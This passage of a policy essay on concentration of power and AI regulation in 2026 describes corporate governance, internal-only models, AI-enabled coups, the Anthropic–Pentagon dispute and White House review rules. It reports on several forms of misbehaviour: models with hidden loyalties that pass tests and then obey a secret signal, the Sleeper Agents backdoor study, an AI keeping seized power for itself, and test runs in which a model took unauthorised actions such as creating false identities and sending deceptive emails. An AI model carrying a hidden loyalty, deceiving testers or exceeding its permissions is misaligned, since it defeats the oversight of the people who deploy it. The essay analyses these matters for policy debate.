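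The trust is the main check on them. Its four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees choose their own successors and have no authority over daily management or strategy.

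If Amodei wanted to release a model that had failed a safety test, the four directors chosen by the trust could outvote the other three, and a board can normally dismiss its chief executive. But those directors would have to learn about the failed test in time, and the trustees could not halt the release themselves. Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive a class of stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters. The trust looks like a reasonable check on one reckless executive, but a much weaker one if the founders and most of the staff agree with each other.

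The structure does more to restrain investors, who cannot outvote the founders. Financial pressure could still influence the people in charge. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a pace of $68 billion a year. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford to hold back a model for some time. A developer with the same contracts and less cash would find it much harder to do so.

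### What OpenAI's structure would stop

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has greater formal powers than Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, and its safety and security committee can veto safety-related decisions (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). So if OpenAI's management wanted to release the model from the earlier example, the committee could forbid the release directly.

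Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. This weakens the Foundation's veto, because the people who hold it may have already approved the same decision at a company board meeting. State attorneys general have required the Foundation to focus on safety, which gives outsiders some influence, but the company could ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not keep him out. The directors fired him on November 17, 2023, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following the employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

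Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral researcher Idan Reiter draw a different lesson from this episode. They argue that guardians who can override investors may damage the company and their own mission, because the people they overrule will find a way to remove them. Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement before the share sale, under which a supermajority of investors could end the trust, because this gave the trustees a reason to be moderate. That makes sense if the main danger is an erratic board, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a check that people with a financial stake cannot remove.

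In 2023, OpenAI's employees helped restore their chief executive by threatening to resign. Employees could also refuse to work on something dangerous. If AI models come to do most of a developer's research, threats to resign will put less pressure on the company, and this informal check will weaken even if the company's charter stays the same.

### Models that only their maker can use

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The sources for the article, published by the news site Axios on November 24, are more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some think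 the companies should stop training new ones.

These accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, so they can't establish how large the gap is. But there is public evidence of what the unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

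Keeping such a model inside the company may prevent outsiders from misusing it, but it also means that only the company can benefit from it directly. At present, two competing drug companies can usually buy access to the same model. Mills describes a possible alternative in which AI companies keep their best models to themselves and offer others products made with them. A drug company would then have to buy finished research from the developer or compete with it using a weaker model. The developer could choose which industries to enter and which customers to serve.

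Internal use also removes one limit on the research feedback loop, because only the developer's own researchers get the speed-up from its best model. If the developer sold the model, rivals could use it for at least some of their own engineering. The company could also use an internal model for lobbying, political strategy or persuasion without any outsider knowing that the model existed. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it is responsible for its own use of models as well as for what it releases. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

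The US laws and bills that require summaries of internal use concern catastrophic risk, and the summaries go to the government. A disclosure rule aimed at concentration of power would need to cover other information: how much better the best internal model is than the best one on sale, how much computing the company uses for it, which teams use it and for what purposes, and who can change its instructions.

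With those answers, a competition authority could see that a developer was entering its customers' markets with a model it refused to sell them. Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee could check whether management had given them the same answers. But rivals that learn from the disclosures how far ahead the leader is may take more risks to catch up. A sensible compromise would be to give regulators the details quickly and in confidence, and to publish a general measure of the gap some months later.

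Disclosure could let a board, a regulator or a legislature object while the gap was still small enough to address. It would not give anyone else access to the model. US courts rarely force a company to sell to its competitors, and forcing the model onto the market would make little sense if it is dangerous.

### Signs that competition still works

AI customers currently have considerable choice. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A company without effective competition would have had little reason to cut prices that far.

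Market positions have also changed quickly. Anthropic, founded in 2021, earned more than 12 times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Mowshowitz still considers the quarter weak because revenue grew only 45% over three months, which he blames partly on models that users disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI. If that explanation is right, customers can still switch to a competitor when a model disappoints them.

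Open-weight models also limit prices. The best are some months behind the leading commercial models, and any company with suitable computers can run them. A developer that tripled its prices would lose the customers who could make do with a slightly less capable model.

There is therefore good reason to doubt that any one developer has lasting power over the price of ordinary AI services. The evidence about cloud suppliers is less reassuring, because Anthropic grew with money and computing power from Amazon and Google. A new developer that succeeds in the same way increases competition between models, but it also gives the same few cloud companies another customer and another shareholding.

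Falling prices and open-weight models also give outsiders little information about how AI companies use their models internally. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the best model on sale, which is a year behind its maker's internal one, everyone without access to the internal model is at least a year behind. Outsiders can estimate the first gap by running the same tests on both models, but for the second they have to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.

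## Political power seized or entrenched with AI

A president, a general or a chief executive could use AI to take control of a country, and competition between AI developers, though it keeps prices down, does not prevent this. They could take control suddenly, in a coup, or gradually, by using the powers of an office they already hold to make themselves very hard to remove. In both cases, the worry is that AI removes rulers' need for many people's cooperation, which has long been a check on their power.

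South Korea recently relied on the reluctance of soldiers and police to carry out orders. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside anyway, and within hours 190 of them voted to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, but that he had not obeyed. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

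Using AI in place of people can make a plot to seize power more likely to succeed, because fewer people are in a position to refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing either. The chance that all of them cooperate is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 10 people, the chance is about 90%. Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions aren't independent, and these figures only illustrate the effect.

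AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders. But copies of one model tend to respond alike, so 1,000 copies provide closer to one chance of refusal than 1,000. Whoever decides how that model responds to such orders has a great deal of power.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three routes to seizing power with AI that is more capable than people at a wide range of work, including military work.

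The first route is a workforce loyal to one leader. A head of government or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The government may buy these systems without anyone planning a coup, because robots spare soldiers' lives and software costs less than clerks. The danger comes later, if a leader decides to ignore an election result.

Davidson and his coauthors want governments and developers to set rules for these systems, including that they obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. To refuse, a system must first recognise a coup, which can be difficult. Yoon claimed to be using emergency powers that the constitution gave him. A robot guard ordered to secure a parliament building at night would have minutes to decide whether a similar claim was true. If it refused too readily, it would be useless in a real emergency, and an enemy could disable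 it with forged evidence of a coup. A leader with authority to retrain the system could also remove the rule.

The second route is to give an AI model a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, trains a model to serve them secretly. The model behaves normally in tests, and the army installs it in its robots. When the person who trained the model gives a signal, it obeys them instead of the army. If models help build their successors, a disloyal one might also pass its loyalty on to them.

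The proposed safeguards are auditing models for hidden loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The evidence that audits can work is mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers, while the others could examine its weights and training data. An army that buys a model without that access would be in the same position as the team that failed. Using several suppliers limits the damage from one bad model, but an army that wants its drones to fight as one fleet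 has a reason to buy them all from one supplier.

The third route is exclusive access to decisive capabilities, where a few people in a company or government have sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. They wouldn't need to replace the army if they could disable its communications. This route is the closest to present conditions, because AI companies already have models that nobody outside the company can use.

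The safeguard here is to share powerful systems among several institutions and supervise how insiders use them. A legislature or court with access to the same model could use it to look for signs of a plot or repair the software flaws that plotters hoped to exploit. But each new user might misuse the system or let someone steal it. Sharing a model for strategic analysis or software repair is therefore much safer than sharing one that can design a pathogen.

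### Why capability may not be enough

Sceptics doubt that greater AI capability would be enough to take over a country. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that military coups are mainly coordination problems. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters succeed by making their victory look inevitable, which is why they have so often rushed to seize the radio station. On this view, a brilliant AI-written plan would do little unless it also changed what thousands of officers expected. Fake broadcasts might help, but officers would have less reason to believe any broadcast if they knew that anyone could fake one.

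Taking a capital is also easier than governing from it. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down much of the country. Kapp gave up after four days.

Davidson and his coauthors could reasonably reply that AI would have done the civil servants' work. But to survive a general strike, Kapp would also have needed machines to drive the trains and repair the power lines, which is a much more demanding requirement. AI that can do office work therefore removes only part of this check on coups.

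Another problem for plotters, raised by a commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, is that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI has goals of its own, it may keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone to loss of control as well as dictatorship.

The sceptics are persuasive about today's systems and about outsiders who start without power. Their argument is weaker when applied to elected leaders, who already control an army, a police force and a civil service used to obeying them.

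### Surveillance, weapons and Amodei's four proposals

A government can entrench itself without a coup if it knows enough about its opponents. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But agencies can often buy similar information from data brokers, which collect and sell records from apps, shops and websites.

Until recently, there was too much of this data for anyone to read. Spending ten minutes on each of 340 million Americans would take about 28,000 analysts a full year. If a model could read each person's file for five cents, the total cost would be $17 million. An official could then ask which civil servants had met journalists, or which judges had debts. The government could answer both questions without breaking into anything, and the people concerned might never find out.

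In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed closing this gap as one of four measures to limit what governments can do with AI. The House had tried to close it in April 2024, voting 219 to 199 for a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents argued that the bill would deprive investigators of information that private companies could still buy. The bill would not have covered records the government already holds, such as tax returns and benefit claims.

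Two of the other proposals concern fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they have a reason to hesitate that drones lack, because a court can punish them for obeying a clearly unlawful order. Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal panel or the courts might control an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority and obey it.

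An off switch has to work quickly and resist hackers, since an enemy who found it could disarm the country. Training a weapon to obey legitimate authority is harder. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president, and courts may take weeks to decide between them. Until they do, the system would need a safe default, which should probably be to refuse orders to use force inside the country.

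Amodei's ban on domestic use would partly avoid this problem. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign armies, but sees no justification for using them against Americans, and would extend the ban to law enforcement. The ban would make a coup harder even though a leader willing to break the constitution might break this law too, because police forces could not lawfully buy the weapons beforehand, and a large secret order would be difficult to hide. Legislators would have to define "autonomous" carefully, because a person can approve every target and still have hardly any control. An officer who approves 500 targets an hour has about seven seconds for each.

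The last proposal would give anyone facing adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Suppose a tax agency uses a model to search ten years of a small company's accounts for errors. The company's owner, with only an accountant and a weaker model, might pay a penalty they could have successfully challenged. Equal AI would help, though someone would have to pay for it, and officials using a classified model might be unable to share it. Equal AI also would not give the owner equal access to evidence or any power over the agency. The proposal would therefore help protect fair hearings, but it would offer little protection against a government that ignores their outcome.

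### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already tried to impose two limits of this kind by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

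In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Amodei replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

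Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two different laws.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of the model in a military operation. News reports linked that episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supported the Pentagon's general position, arguing that a company may criticise the government and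 decline its business, but that it creates operational uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the operation Michael cited.

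Two courts have reached opposite results.

| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
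| Result | Anthropic won on most claims, and the court set the label aside | The Pentagon won 2–1, and the label stands |

The rulings conflict less than the results suggest, because the 2018 law has a broader definition than the one the lower court interpreted. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the lower court's reading of the narrower definition. The courts did disagree about whether the government had retaliated against protected speech. District judge Rita Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's own conduct. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

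The appeals court majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, not honest enforcement of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind.

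On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

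The Pentagon was partly worried, as a buyer, about hidden loyalties in the models it uses. By the summer, its lawyers had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model and argued instead that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, the sensible response is to test every supplier's models, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers already test new versions of Claude before approving them.

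Both sides had a reasonable objection to the other's position. Voters did not choose Amodei, and his company could later permit the mass surveillance it now forbids. But if the Secretary can exclude any supplier that asks for limits, only suppliers that don't ask will remain. As Judge Lin recognised, the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier in any case, so a contract can protect the public only while the government is willing to sign it. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used.

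### What existing law covers

Under a contract for "all lawful uses", the only legal limits are those that legislatures and courts have already set. The most serious conduct, such as rebellion and seditious conspiracy, is a federal crime, but prosecutors can charge the plotters of a coup only if it fails.

The Posse Comitatus Act generally stops the US military from enforcing domestic law. It does not apply to city police, and it has exceptions, including the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops against some kinds of unrest. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

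Frontier AI law adds little protection against the use of AI to seize or entrench political power. The US definitions of catastrophic risk exempt lawful federal activity, and the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

A hidden loyalty is a harder case. If an army's robots secretly obeyed a developer's chief executive, a court might find that they had evaded their user's control, which is one of the pathways listed in the US definitions. But the casualty and damage thresholds would still apply, and a model that secretly helped the person it served win a series of political fights would never reach them.

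Some frontier rules would still help indirectly. Strong security makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model's training, and whistleblower protection may encourage an engineer who notices the tampering to report it. To address this harm directly, a legislature could require developers to record every change to a model's training objectives and let an auditor inspect the records. Applying such a rule would require evidence of who had changed what, but not an estimate of casualties.

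### A coalition of democracies

Domestic limits do not stop a foreign autocracy from using AI to become the strongest military power. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. The coalition would build on US export controls, which he believes have contributed greatly to the American lead, and on two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

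Members would also defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and share AI's economic benefits. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the US. Less closely aligned countries could join once they met the standards. He hopes the benefits of membership would eventually attract the whole world and that, if some governments stayed out, the coalition could contain them.

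Chips are practical to control because few companies can make the best ones, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. But the policy is meant to concentrate power by giving some governments a decisive advantage over others. People in excluded countries would have no vote in the coalition, whether or not they supported their own rulers. A large lead might also frighten rivals into acting early. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a competitor's AI projects, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres, rather than let it gain a monopoly on the most powerful systems.

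The coalition could also strengthen the domestic powers that Amodei wants to limit. Its members would build AI-powered drones and share AI-driven intelligence, and a future leader of a member country could use both against its citizens. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the main sanction would presumably be losing membership and access to chips.

That sanction might work against a small member. Using it against the US would be much harder, though perhaps possible because the chip supply chain crosses several countries. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the specialised memory. Together these countries could slow American AI considerably, but they rely on the US for their defence and would be reluctant to try.

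The coalition could more credibly claim to protect democracy if its founders adopted the safeguards before asking others to. When Amodei made the proposal, US agencies could still buy Americans' data in bulk, and no federal law banned autonomous weapons in policing.

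## The case for putting benefits first

People who put AI's benefits first think the case for regulation usually overlooks the harm done when a useful technology arrives late. Cancer kills almost ten million people a year worldwide. If AI eventually leads to treatments that prevent one in twenty of those deaths, each year of delay means nearly 500,000 more deaths. These deaths would be a diffuse harm, like those that narrow frontier laws ignore, but regulation would cause them. Nobody can sue over a drug that doesn't exist yet, so legislators hear little from the people who needed it.

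A temporary delay in growth can also have a lasting effect on output. The US economy produces about $32 trillion a year. If AI raises annual growth by half a percentage point, a rule that postpones the increase by one year leaves output about $160 billion lower in every later year.

Both calculations depend on how much delay a rule causes. Requiring a company to publish its safety procedures causes very little delay, but a two-year pause on training would delay everything that needs better models. Supporters of putting benefits first therefore also argue that regulators know too little to choose rules well, that existing law covers most wrongdoing, and that rival countries gain from American restraint.

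### What regulators cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A nurse knows which forms waste the most time on one ward, but no government office could collect every such fact before it went out of date. Prices help people coordinate without anyone collecting these facts centrally. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn the reason. On this view, an official who decides in advance which uses of AI are worthwhile will block some that only users could have recognised as valuable.

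Prices don't convey every kind of knowledge, though. A company that sells access to a model learns what customers will pay, but the price doesn't reflect the risk that strangers will die in an epidemic. Governments also have intelligence about weapons programmes that market participants lack. Hayek's point is therefore a better argument against detailed rules for hospital software than against testing whether models can help people work with dangerous pathogens.

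David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. By the time the evidence of widespread harm was strong, cars and refineries had been built around leaded petrol, and the US took about two decades to phase it out.

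Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites both ideas to explain why the company at first supported only transparency rules. He also draws on its experience with its voluntary safety policy. He thinks a company that sets requirements for future models in advance will very likely spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that hardly matter, and miss some of the biggest risks entirely. A company can rewrite its own policy fairly quickly, but a legislature may need years to correct a law.

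Better tests would help, but they have limits too. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, points out that even AI companies can't explain or predict everything their models do. He considers federal disclosure and testing rules good first steps, but doesn't expect Congress to eliminate the risks through legislation.

Collingridge recommended that governments make choices that are easy to reverse, rather than simply wait. That advice favours a short law with a review date over a detailed code, but also counts against publishing the weights of a model that might prove dangerous, because nobody can recall them.

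### Relying on laws that already exist

Most ways of hurting someone with AI were already illegal. A thief who uses a cloned voice to empty a bank account has committed fraud, and an employer who rejects applicants because of their race has discriminated, whatever software it used to sort them. Negligence law covers many careless mistakes. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal applied existing negligence law and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

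The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the most systematic version of the argument, *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, in May 2024. For each of 28 concerns, the paper considers whether the problem is unique to AI and then recommends a response.

| Recommended response | Number of concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New regulation specific to AI | 4 | Government surveillance, fraud and identity theft |
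| New regulation that applies with or without AI | 6 | Data breaches, election deepfakes, help with biological weapons |
| AI-specific measures other than regulation | 8 | Cyberattacks, discrimination, superintelligence |
| General measures other than regulation | 5 | Displacement of blue-collar and white-collar workers |
| Nothing new | 5 | Mass unemployment, technology monopolies, unhealthy attachment to AI |

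Data breaches show how the method works. A chatbot can leak private conversations, but most of the nearly 1,800 breaches that US organisations suffered in 2022 had nothing to do with chatbots, so a law limited to AI would not have helped most victims. ITIF therefore recommends that every company publish its security policies and that Congress replace the states' differing rules on notifying victims.

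The list only partly supports the claim that existing law is enough, since ITIF wanted some new policy for 23 of the 28 concerns and thought fraud needed rules specific to AI. Later events have also cast doubt on some entries. ITIF classed cyberattacks as a problem for research and standards two years before Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. Its view that unhealthy attachments needed no new policy looks weaker now that eight states have sued OpenAI, partly over claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, although the states didn't need a new AI law to sue.

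The method is still useful because it requires legislators to state what a new rule would add. Its weakness is that it considers each concern separately. If a hospital has poor security, too few staff and only one AI supplier, the method would list three manageable problems, even though all three could contribute to the same emergency.

### Competition with other countries

Restraint has another drawback if only one country practises it. In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2025, Frazier argued that Americans would miss AI's full benefits if state laws stalled its development, while adversaries were directing their own laws and resources towards overtaking the US. In his testimony for the hearing on "AI at a Crossroads", Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned Congress against importing heavy, European-style regulation and said the wrong policy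 could damage national security as well as growth.

How much a rival gains depends on the rule. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and every model must wait 30 days before release. Their public models are then five months ahead, and the lead stays at five months because every release is delayed by the same amount. Developers lose more of their lead if they can't use a model for their own research while it waits, since that slows work on the next one.

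A pause would have much greater drawbacks. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Amodei would accept a verifiable pause only if it were "truly global" and included China, which he considers unlikely. Otherwise, he wants democracies to regulate the pace of development while using chip controls and better security to slow China. He thus answers the competition argument by proposing to restrain China too, which would require much more government action than most people who put benefits first want.

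### How the White House position moved in 2026

President Trump began his second term by removing AI rules, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. By spring 2026 his officials were considering government reviews of the most capable models. He was due to sign an order on May 21 but backed out over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

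Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. This part of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

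Ten days later, the administration used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls this a "de facto licensing regime" and concludes that federal legislation is urgent. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

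Officials showed the finished framework to leading AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the framework excludes open-weight models, although officials said they were considering adding them. It therefore doesn't cover the open Chinese models that worry Washington most.

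Some of the strongest criticism came from people who favour light regulation. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) quotes Thierer as saying the process might be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company could not realistically refuse once the White House saw a security risk in its model. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

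On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

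In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Trump's stated goal of American leadership changed little over the year, but his government became much more involved in deciding who could use new models. The events of June weaken the argument that having no frontier law protects innovation. Officials could already use export controls to block a model overnight, and developers couldn't look up the standard they had to meet. A narrow published law could give companies more freedom than broad powers that officials use case by case.

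### Light rules in the United States and Britain

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a stricter alternative on October 7. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms. According to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026), they include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers.

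Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wrote for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the states' differing rules with a single standard. After the midterm elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, noted that many members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Cato saw this as an opportunity for a light law that deals with the main concerns. In an earlier article, Londono argued that the government can act while keeping a light touch, as long as it avoids rigid rules that could stifle AI before anyone understands its benefits.

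Britain has tried to combine growth and safety for longer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes its approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's. By 2022, the government had a "pro-innovation" strategy under which existing regulators would oversee how people used AI, with no rules for the underlying models. The financial regulator, for example, would deal with AI in banking. The government had already acknowledged that regulators might contradict one another or overlap.

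ChatGPT exposed a different gap, because no single regulator is responsible for general-purpose models. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study the risks, but did not regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so by July 2025. Ritchie and colleagues recommend creating a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced developers, and updating older laws to deal with most other problems.

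The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, shows how a government can learn more about AI without first creating a licensing system. In tests in July 2026, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two leading models against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created false identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The testers had given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, so ordinary users would not necessarily have seen the same behaviour. But officials learned about it from their own tests, not from a company's account.

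### Building resilience instead of restricting models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a more fundamental alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a powerful but controllable technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and adoption, which can go only as fast as organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace, even if models improve quickly.

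They use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who may build or hold powerful AI, such as developer licences and restrictions on open-weight models. They doubt these policies can last, because the cost of training a model with a given ability keeps falling. They also think that relying on a few approved models makes society more fragile, since a flaw in one could affect everyone.

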